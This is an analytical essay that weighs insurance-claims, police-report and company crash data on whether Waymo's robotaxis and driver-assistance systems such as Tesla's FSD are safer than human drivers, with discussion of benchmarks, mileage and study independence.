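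Waymo explained why its cars had passed school buses in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do, and it then sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus and moved the car past it. The defect affected 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions. Without a collision there was no damage to claim for, so a fleet-wide fault in a situation involving children would have left Waymo's claim rate unchanged.

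Waymo finished installing a fix by November 17, 2025, but on January 12, 2026, one of its cars passed a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, says the empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove on.

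Five human drivers also passed the same bus. None of the six vehicles hit anyone, so this dangerous driving would not appear in a claims comparison. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six.

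A robotaxi can do serious harm without hitting anyone if it delays emergency services. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Some cars had also failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). To win a claim, a patient who reached hospital ten minutes late would have to prove that the delay, and not the illness, caused the injury. Few people would know that a robotaxi had held up their ambulance. California has chosen to penalize companies directly when their vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

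Liability claims also leave out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's cars and pedestrians and cyclists. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how a Waymo car tried on November 6, 2026, to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris from a freeway near San Francisco. Officers closed the gap and the car returned to its lane. Even if someone hurt in a near miss had filed a claim, the 2024 study would have left it out because it excluded all claims that involved no contact.

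Human drivers also have near misses and block ambulances, so a list of Waymo's failures doesn't show that its cars do these things more often. A fair comparison needs counts for both groups and a measure of exposure, which for school buses would be the number of times a vehicle meets a stopped bus. The bus in the January incident had cameras that filmed every vehicle passing its stop arms, so the school district could count violations by Waymo's cars and by human drivers. If it also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could compare the two violation rates without waiting for collisions.

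## Do crash-report studies confirm the claims result?

Waymo had a commercial interest in the outcome of both claims studies, although Di Lillo and colleagues state that the collaboration was unpaid. Waymo employees co-wrote the studies, Waymo supplied the record of claims against its own cars, and Swiss Re keeps the claims data for human drivers private. Crash reports offer a partial check, because companies must file them with the federal government and anyone can download them.

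### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026, IIHS published the most detailed check by outsiders, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same four urban areas. It used no insurance claims, so an error in Swiss Re's files could not affect its result.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from all robotaxi companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while the automation was off, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

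For each of the 736 crashes, three researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, 22% of the total, as police-reportable. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of those cars were driverless.

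In just under 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes per million miles, Waymo (human) | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo (human) |
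|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (4.63) | −76% | 0.25 (1.36) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (2.40) | −35% | 0.31 (1.28) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (4.01) | −71% | 0.39 (1.75) |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 (3.48) | +4% | 0.00 (1.44) |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 (4.06) | −68% | 0.28 (1.51) |

The Austin figure means very little. Waymo had two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance.

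### How much depends on the researchers' judgment?

The comparison depends heavily on which crashes the researchers decided a person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, 88% below the human rate. Waymo would match the human rate if 203 of the 372 were police-reportable, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

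The researchers tested their decisions by looking for any mention of police involvement in the federal data. They found it in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. Because the "no" group is so large, these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. This suggests that they counted too few Waymo crashes, although they concluded that they had, if anything, counted too many and so judged the company too harshly.

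If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and Waymo's rate would be 59% below the human rate instead of 68%. The 59% figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because officers may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car, and they don't write a report for every crash they attend.

The injury result depends on how the researchers treated seven Waymo crashes in which nobody recorded how badly anyone was hurt. They did not count these among Waymo's 14 injury crashes, and they left out similar human crashes too. Including these crashes on both sides reduces the difference from 81% to 75%.

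Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with occupied Waymo cars. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the occupied cars' did, there would have been about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21. Waymo's rate of such crashes would then be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%, so empty cars account for some of the injury result, but not most of it.

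### The human mileage

Teoh and colleagues took human drivers' mileage from federal estimates of how far all vehicles travel in each urban area, a total of 222 billion miles. Unlike the claims studies, they excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

Some crash records did not identify the type of road, so the researchers used road names to decide which crashes happened on freeways. They also checked satellite images, but road names can mislead because some numbered state routes in California run along ordinary streets. If they excluded a crash on such a street as a freeway crash but still counted the miles driven there, the human crash rate would be too low.

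The estimates of human mileage also changed abruptly in 2024, falling by 18% in Phoenix and rising by 29% in San Francisco. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in how states report. The number of human crashes in the San Francisco area hardly changed that year, so the higher mileage lowered the human crash rate from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. At the 2023 mileage, the rate would have been 2.61. Waymo's 2024 rate there was 1.41, which is 31% below 2.03 and 46% below 2.61.

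The overall comparison pools the four areas without weighting them by Waymo's mileage. The Los Angeles area accounted for 41% of human drivers' miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles, as the claims studies did, lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84. Waymo's reduction falls by only one percentage point, to 67%.

### Crashes that Waymo's cars caused

The claims studies found reductions of 88% for property damage and 92% for injury, larger than the Institute's 68% and 81%. The main reason is probably that liability claims leave out most crashes that other people cause, while the Institute counted every crash regardless of fault.

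Rear-end crashes allow a direct test, because the driver behind is usually responsible. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This is close to the pattern inferred from the claims data, in which Waymo's cars caused about 92% fewer injury crashes but were involved in only about 50% fewer injury crashes caused by others. But the 91% figure is based on just two crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 63% to 98%. The uncertainty range for the 40% reduction just includes zero.

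The researchers also judged whether the Waymo car was the main contributor to each of the 64 crashes. They answered "yes" for five and "maybe" for another five. Counting all ten, Waymo's rate over 50 million miles was 0.20 per million. If human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their own crashes, their comparable rate was 2.03, and Waymo's was 90% lower. This assumption is rough, but it gives a result between the two claims figures.

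### Waymo's own crash data

Waymo publishes its own comparison and updates it regularly. The latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times as many as the Institute's study. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than expected for human drivers (about 182 instead of about 1,023), 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

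The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and took human crash rates from state police records. Waymo raises the police-recorded injury rate by 47% to allow for unreported crashes and reweights its human benchmarks by location.

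To account for unreported crashes, Waymo adds missing crashes to the human count, while the Institute removes minor crashes from Waymo's count. Without Waymo's correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such correction.

In an earlier paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used 7.1 million miles of driving up to October 2023 and estimated 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below a human benchmark of 2.80. Waymo's rate is now 0.67. The earlier rate was based on about three crashes and is compatible with anything from 0.09 to 1.23, so the difference doesn't show that the cars got worse. The larger record is more useful for judging whether the reduction lasted as Waymo expanded, and the reduction in that record has changed very little.

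The serious-injury count may still rise. Waymo waits for a police report before it counts an injury as serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get one before publication. Only about three serious-injury crashes have been counted so far, so one or two more confirmed by late reports would noticeably change the rate, but they wouldn't change the conclusion.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
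|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

When Waymo announced an earlier update, it quoted Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who thought that consistent results across locations strengthened the conclusions. Waymo's own crash rates are similar everywhere, between 0.52 and 0.86. But the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the reduction in each city depends more on the benchmark than on Waymo's rate there. San Francisco has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%.

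### Why the San Francisco results differ

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in crashes with injuries in San Francisco, while the Institute reports a 35% reduction there in all police-reportable crashes. The difference in crash type explains part of the gap. For injury crashes alone, the Institute's data show a 76% reduction. That figure is based on five Waymo crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 92%, so it is compatible with Waymo's 90%.

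The human benchmarks still differ by a factor of about five, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.28 for the Institute. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5, and its reweighting towards busier districts added 38% in the study of its driving up to mid-2024. Together these adjustments roughly double the human rate, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 that they don't explain.

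Most of the rest probably comes from geography. The Institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's driverless cars were then mostly inside the city. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues put the human rate of police-reported crashes within the city at 5.86 per million miles in 2022, compared with the Institute's 2.40 for the region. With the city rate as the benchmark, the Institute's count of Waymo crashes would put Waymo's crash rate 73% below the human rate instead of 35%. After reweighting by location, the reduction would be 81%.

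Missing police records may also have lowered the Institute's human rate. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The data give this some support, since somebody was hurt or killed in 53% of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% around Phoenix. San Francisco's drivers may have more dangerous crashes, but it is more likely that police there record fewer minor ones. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reports would also widen this gap. If so, the Institute compared Waymo's crashes, including minor ones, with a human record that left out many minor crashes.

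The 35% reduction is also imprecise because it is based on 25 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 58%. The result for all crashes in San Francisco is therefore weak evidence about the size of Waymo's advantage there, and the regional benchmark probably makes the estimated reduction too small.

Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco has also changed. In an earlier release, it was 7.91 injury crashes per million miles, 18% above the current figure. Waymo's own rate was also higher then, at 0.88, so the reduction was 89%, almost the same as now.

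Even in a comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo, its own injury rate is 48% lower than the Institute's uncorrected human rate for the region (0.67 against 1.28). Waymo's rate includes complaints as minor as a sore wrist, while the human rate includes only injuries recorded by police.

### Could these methods detect a worse fleet?

A method that made every robotaxi look safe would be useless. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, provides a test. Chen and Shladover calculated crash rates for both companies and for Uber drivers in the city:

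| Who was driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise had 44 crashes over 0.73 million miles. At the Uber drivers' rate, it would have had about 11. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but robotaxi companies had to report minor scrapes that Uber drivers could leave unreported. Comparing Cruise with Waymo avoids that problem because both followed the same federal reporting rules. Cruise's crash rate was more than four times Waymo's.

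However, Cruise's mileage in this comparison may be too low. Chen and Shladover counted all of its driverless crashes in San Francisco, but took its miles from reports on services that could carry passengers. Crashes during any driverless testing outside those services would be counted, but the miles would not. Cruise had published results for its first million miles, presumably driverless, which is more than the 0.73 million in the table. Its crash rate would still be three times Waymo's if it had driven a million miles, and the two rates would be equal at 3.1 million. The test therefore suggests that crash reports can show that one fleet is worse than another, but only if the mileage is right.

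Cruise, by contrast, had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers. Its benchmark was the Michigan project's high rate for human ride-hail drivers, 64.9 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover's rate for Uber drivers was less than a quarter of that. A human benchmark that is too high can make a bad fleet look good even when the data include every robotaxi crash.

The Institute's study could not answer the question because Cruise published no matching mileage for its crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise and judged its car a likely or possible main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. The crash counts are too small to show a real difference. More importantly, these percentages don't measure how often the cars crash, since a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the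 same percentages.

Larger studies without mileage data have the same limitation. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. After matching crashes with similar features, it estimated that the odds of a crash involving an ADS vehicle rather than a human-driven one were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk, and nearly twice as high in turns. But because the data included only crashes, a fleet that prevented most of its daytime crashes and only some of its crashes at dusk would stand out at dusk, even if it were safer than human drivers at every hour. These results can help engineers decide where to look for weaknesses, but they don't measure risk per mile.

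### Phantom braking and raw crash counts

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, took a much less favourable view of robotaxis. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, Cummings studied Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California and found a relatively high number of crashes, many of them possibly avoidable. Cummings blamed "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no good reason, and software that copes poorly with how people drive.

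Part of the usual reply concerns how to calculate crash rates. Raw robotaxi counts include very minor contact, and Waymo also warns against confusing the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate looks twice as high if the analyst divides the single human crash by both drivers' miles.

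American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing Waymo's 372 raw crashes by its mileage and comparing the result with 1.9 would make its crash rate look almost four times that of human drivers. After the Institute removed minor crashes and used the right unit, crashed vehicles per mile, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

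A claims study could miss crashes caused by phantom braking, because the insurer of the driver behind usually pays. But if phantom braking caused many crashes, a study of all crashes should show other vehicles hitting Waymo's cars from behind unusually often. The Institute found that the rate of such crashes was 40% below the rate for human drivers. Waymo's larger data set has 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected.

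These figures make it unlikely that phantom braking cancels out Waymo's safety advantage. It could still cause some crashes, since the reduction is much smaller than the 96% that Waymo reports for injury crashes at intersections. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some are unavoidable, such as when the car is waiting at a red light. Better braking might prevent others, but the totals don't show how many there are of each kind.

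Reading individual reports can help with that. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. Cummings assessed the earlier crashes differently, perhaps because that study also covered Cruise and Zoox. Both assessments depend on judgments about whether a crash was avoidable.

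### How independent is the evidence?

Journalists called the Institute's study independent, and in important ways it is. IIHS supported the work, and its researchers decided which crashes to count and chose a human benchmark that Waymo had not built. However, they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes.

That reliance carries a risk, as a Cruise crash in October 2023 showed. A human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). Researchers who had only Cruise's account could have misjudged how serious the crash was and who had contributed to it. The pedestrian received a settlement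 of roughly $10 million. One advantage of claims data is that an injured person's demand for money creates a record even if the company is unwilling to describe what happened.

Nothing suggests that Waymo has hidden enough crashes to overturn the Institute's result. It would have had to conceal about 139 police-reportable crashes, more than twice as many as the researchers found, even though other drivers, police officers and insurers would have known about many of them. The result would also be overturned if Waymo had driven less than a third of the distance it reported. Small omissions from crash descriptions are more plausible, and could have changed some "yes" answers to "no".

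The researchers also have closer ties than their different employers suggest. Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist with Scanlon, Kusano and Victor of Waymo, Di Lillo of Swiss Re, and Flannagan, whom Waymo quoted in support of its results. Scanlon and Victor worked on both the 2024 claims study and Waymo's crash-rate papers. People who agree on a method may overlook the same problems, though working together on a checklist is no reason to distrust anyone's results.

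The checklist recommends matching places and roads and reconciling the different rules for reporting crashes. The Institute's researchers cite the checklist in support of choosing the conservative option when uncertain, so they counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can hide unequal gains in safety. For example, one fleet might average 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another might average 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

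None of the studies meets all of these standards. The claims studies mixed freeways with streets, the Institute compared San Francisco's streets with a whole region, and Waymo applies a national estimate of unreported crashes to individual cities. The flaws are different, however, as are the sources of the human data:

| Evidence | Source of Waymo's events | Who decided what to count | Source of the human rate | Reduction in injury claims or crashes |
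|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 claims study | Waymo's claims | Waymo and Swiss Re | Swiss Re's claims and estimated mileage | 92% |
| Institute's study | Waymo's federal crash reports | The Institute | Police records and federal mileage estimates | 81% |
| Waymo's latest data | Waymo's federal crash reports | Waymo | Police records, with corrections | 82% |

The Institute's result does not depend on Swiss Re's mileage estimates, and the claims result does not depend on a correction for unreported crashes, so a single flaw could produce all three results only if it lay in something they share, such as Waymo's mileage. Their agreement makes it much more likely that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities.

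The studies' agreement does less to rule out luck, because they partly cover the same driving. If Waymo had unusually few crashes by chance in its first 25 million miles, all three records would include that period. But about 220 million of the miles in Waymo's latest data were driven after the Institute's study period ended, and the reduction in injury crashes has stayed above 80%. For most of those later miles, the only analysis is Waymo's own, although the company publishes the data others would need to repeat the calculation.

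## What do insurers' data show about other automated vehicles?

The largest claims studies of automated vehicles other than Waymo's concern cars that assist a human driver. They come from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister body of IIHS. HLDI's records cover about 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI has repeatedly found fewer claims against cars with automatic emergency braking, but it has found no clear further reduction from partial automation (Level 2).

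### Comparing cars of the same model

An insurer's files may not distinguish a Mazda with automatic emergency braking from one of the same model and year without it, because the vehicle identification number doesn't show optional equipment. HLDI gets a list of the equipped cars from the manufacturer and compares them with the cars not on the list. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) did this for 11.3 million insured vehicle-years.

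A regression model then estimates how much a feature changes the claim rate among otherwise similar cars:

Expected claims = vehicle-years × e^(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + βf)

Here f is 1 for a car with the feature and 0 for a car without it. The x terms include the model, model year, calendar year, state, local density of vehicles, and the driver's age group, gender and marital status. The feature multiplies claim frequency by e^β. For Mazda's basic braking package, β was −0.0265 for collision claims. Since e^(−0.0265) is about 0.974, equipped cars had 2.6% fewer collision claims.

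This design removes several differences that remain in the Waymo comparison. Both groups of Mazdas have the same size and structure, private owners drive both, and the same insurers handle their claims. HLDI also doesn't need to estimate mileage, as long as equipped and unequipped cars travel about the same distance in a year. They may not always do so, because people with long highway commutes have more reason to pay for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

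Each package in the table adds features to the one above it:

| Mazda package | Share of vehicle-years | Change in property-damage claim frequency | Change in property-damage cost per vehicle-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking and collision warning | 13% | −13% | −10% |
| Plus adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | 3% | −16% | −14% |
| Plus lane departure prevention | 5% | −19% | −21% |
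| Plus pedestrian detection | 32% | −30% | −33% |
| Plus driver fatigue alert | 5% | −23% | −27% |
| Plus automatic braking in reverse | 2% | −39% | −37% |

The 13% for the basic package is close to the 14% that Odom cites for emergency braking across manufacturers. Cars with the basic package also had 9% fewer bodily-injury claims. The differences between rows are harder to interpret, because the larger packages came on newer cars with better versions of the older features. Reverse braking probably accounts for much of the last improvement, since it prevents low-speed parking collisions, which make up most insurance claims according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026).

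This method becomes less precise once a safety feature is widespread. Emergency braking with pedestrian detection became standard on Mazdas from model year 2019, which left few unequipped cars of the same age to compare. The injury estimates for the larger packages are therefore very imprecise, and even the 21% reduction for the largest package was not statistically significant.

### Does partial automation add anything?

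None of those Mazda packages steers continuously. BMW's top package did, and HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compared it with simpler ones over 8.0 million vehicle-years:

| BMW package | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane departure warnings | +2.7% | +6.9% |
| Plus emergency braking | −12.8% | −18.9% |
| Plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% | −25.9% |
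| Plus lane steering and front cross-traffic alert | −25.0% | −31.0% |

Adding lane steering and the cross-traffic alert left property-damage claims almost unchanged. The injury figures differed more, but the 25.9% was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that the extra features helped. Results for the Nissan Rogue were similar. Property-damage claims were 8% lower with emergency braking and a collision warning, and neither adaptive cruise control nor Nissan's partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, reduced them further, according to IIHS (2024).

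These results don't rule out a modest benefit while the system is on. HLDI's data don't show whether the driver had switched it on or what kind of road the car was on. If 10% of a car's claims arise in conditions where its driver would use the system, and the system prevents half of those, total claims would fall by only 5%. Cars with BMW's top package made up about 2% of the insured years, and those with the package below it under 1%. If such cars have about three property-damage claims per 100 insured years, the margin of error in comparing the two groups would be roughly 5% or more either way, too wide to detect a 5% drop reliably.

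Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for a hidden benefit in police reports from 17 states, which show the type of crash and road. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, the front-to-rear crash rate was 49% lower for Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning, and 62% lower for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT was the same on slow roads as on fast ones, even though drivers have little reason to use it on slow roads. Below 37 mph, it can center the car in its lane only when there is another vehicle to follow.

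Cicchino concluded that other differences between the cars or their drivers were responsible. Headlights were probably one of those differences. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The differences in crash rates were also greatest in the dark.

### The people who choose the feature

Differences in insurance losses can reflect the buyers as well as the cars. IIHS's *Auto insurance* notes that losses are high for large two-door cars, a group made up of versions of the Dodge Challenger, which seems to appeal to aggressive drivers. Comparing cars of the same model removes most of that effect, but buyers of the same model still choose different options. HLDI can adjust for a driver's age and marital status but not directly for caution, and cautious people may be more willing to pay for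 safety equipment.

One result in the Mazda study suggests that differences like these remain. Cars that displayed speed limits and other traffic signs to the driver had 6% more property-damage claims than similar cars without the display, a statistically significant increase. The display is unlikely to cause crashes, so the increase could come from some other difference between the owners or cars, or it could be a chance result among the many that HLDI tested. Effects of a few percent in these studies therefore deserve caution, but reductions of 30% or 39% are much harder to explain by differences between buyers.

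### Tesla's crash figures

HLDI's early results for Tesla resembled those for BMW and Nissan. The institute studied Model S cars from 2014 to 2016 and found that their crash-avoidance features together reduced damage and injury claims by other people. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, lowered claims only for damage to the Tesla itself, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018).

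Tesla's current supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), handles far more kinds of road. In March 2024, IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters that insurance data showed "no reduction in claims" from the more advanced assistance systems. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported the remark alongside ratings of FSD and other systems. Harkey was speaking about such systems in general, and Tesla has since updated its software many times.

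Tesla publishes crash figures, not insurance claims data. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag. It compared both with a national average of one per 702,000 miles, a comparison Electrek (2025) calls "highly misleading".

Road type alone could produce much of the gap between Tesla's two figures, which amount to an 84% lower crash rate with Autopilot. In a study that Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite, the crash rate on interstates was a fifth of the urban rate. If Tesla owners had those crash rates, used Autopilot only on interstates and drove themselves only in town, the crash rate with Autopilot would be 80% lower even if the software had no effect on safety. Real drivers don't divide their trips this neatly, but the example shows why the crash rates should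 be compared on the same types of road.

### What Lemonade's discount rests on

In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners a discount of about 50% on each mile driven with FSD in use. The offer started in Arizona on January 26, in Oregon a month later and in Colorado in June, according to Recamara (2026), in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. For an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year, 6,000 of them with FSD on, at a normal rate of 6 cents a mile, the discount lowers the annual mileage charge from $600 to $420.

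Lemonade (2026) said that the price reflected "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk". According to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026), Tesla gives Lemonade access to vehicle data, which Lemonade feeds into models that distinguish automated from human driving. Lemonade does not appear to have published how many miles were driven with FSD on or how many claims came from those miles, so outsiders can't calculate a claim rate.

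The discount could also be justified even if FSD doesn't make driving safer. If owners mostly use it on quiet roads in good weather, those miles will lead to fewer claims, and an insurer can sensibly charge less for them. Lemonade needs to predict what a mile with FSD will cost, while a safety researcher needs to know what the same mile would have cost with the person driving. Finding that out would take claims and mileage data for both modes on the same kinds of road, and a rule for classifying crashes in which the driver took over just before impact.

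In November 2026, *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reported a rise in the company's gross loss ratio, the cost of claims divided by premiums. But Lemonade also insures homes, renters and pets, so this company-wide ratio doesn't isolate the effect of FSD.

Loss ratios from Tesla's own insurance business are similarly hard to interpret, because a high one could mean that Teslas crash often, cost a lot to repair or have cheap policies. The financial statements that American insurers file with state regulators give total premiums and losses by line of business and don't separate miles driven with FSD from miles driven without it. New York regulators rejected a policy that Tesla proposed because it would have covered only Teslas, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). An insurer that covers only Teslas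 has no claims of its own from other makes to use as a benchmark.

### A record shared by driver and software

Even complete claims data for FSD would measure the driver and the software together. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene, and drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 such mistakes. Over a million miles, the software would make 1,000 of these mistakes, but only one would lead to a crash.

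An update then cuts the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but drivers come to trust the software more and miss one mistake in 100. Over a million miles, the software now makes 100 mistakes and there is still one crash, so the claim rate hasn't changed. The software makes a tenth as many mistakes, but drivers miss ten times as large a share of them. With nobody supervising, the updated software would crash 100 times over the same distance.

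A low claim rate for supervised driving is therefore weak evidence that the car is ready to drive alone. It can show that the car and driver are safe together, which matters to the owner and the insurer, but this holds only while drivers stay as attentive as they were when the data were collected. The same is true of Waymo's supervised miles.

### Zoox, Baidu, Pony.ai, Tesla's robotaxis and trucks

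The HLDI studies and Lemonade's discount concern cars with a person in the driver's seat, so they can't show how safe other driverless fleets are. Waymo's record can't show this either, because Cruise's reported crash rate was much higher than Waymo's.

To repeat the Waymo claims study for Zoox, Baidu, Pony.ai or Tesla's robotaxis, an analyst would need each company's claims and its driverless miles in each city. A company's announced total of autonomous miles is only part of this. The analyst would also need a Chinese benchmark for Baidu's and Pony.ai's fleets in China, because repair prices and compensation rules there differ from American ones.

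Even a small fleet could drive enough miles to show a claim rate significantly below the human one. At the human claim rates in the 2024 Waymo study, this would take about 1.2 million driverless miles with no property-damage claims, or about 3.5 million with no injury claims.

The right benchmark for driverless trucks is human truck drivers on the same highways. A loaded truck does more damage in a crash than a car, so claim severity would matter more than it does for taxis. A truck driven mostly on freeways also has fewer chances to scrape a parked car, so comparing it with city drivers would make its software look safer than it is.

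### Is a low premium evidence of safety?

An insurer that sets its prices too low loses money, so a discount is more than an opinion. But a premium has to cover several things besides crashes:

Premium = claim frequency × claim severity + expenses + margin for profit and uncertainty

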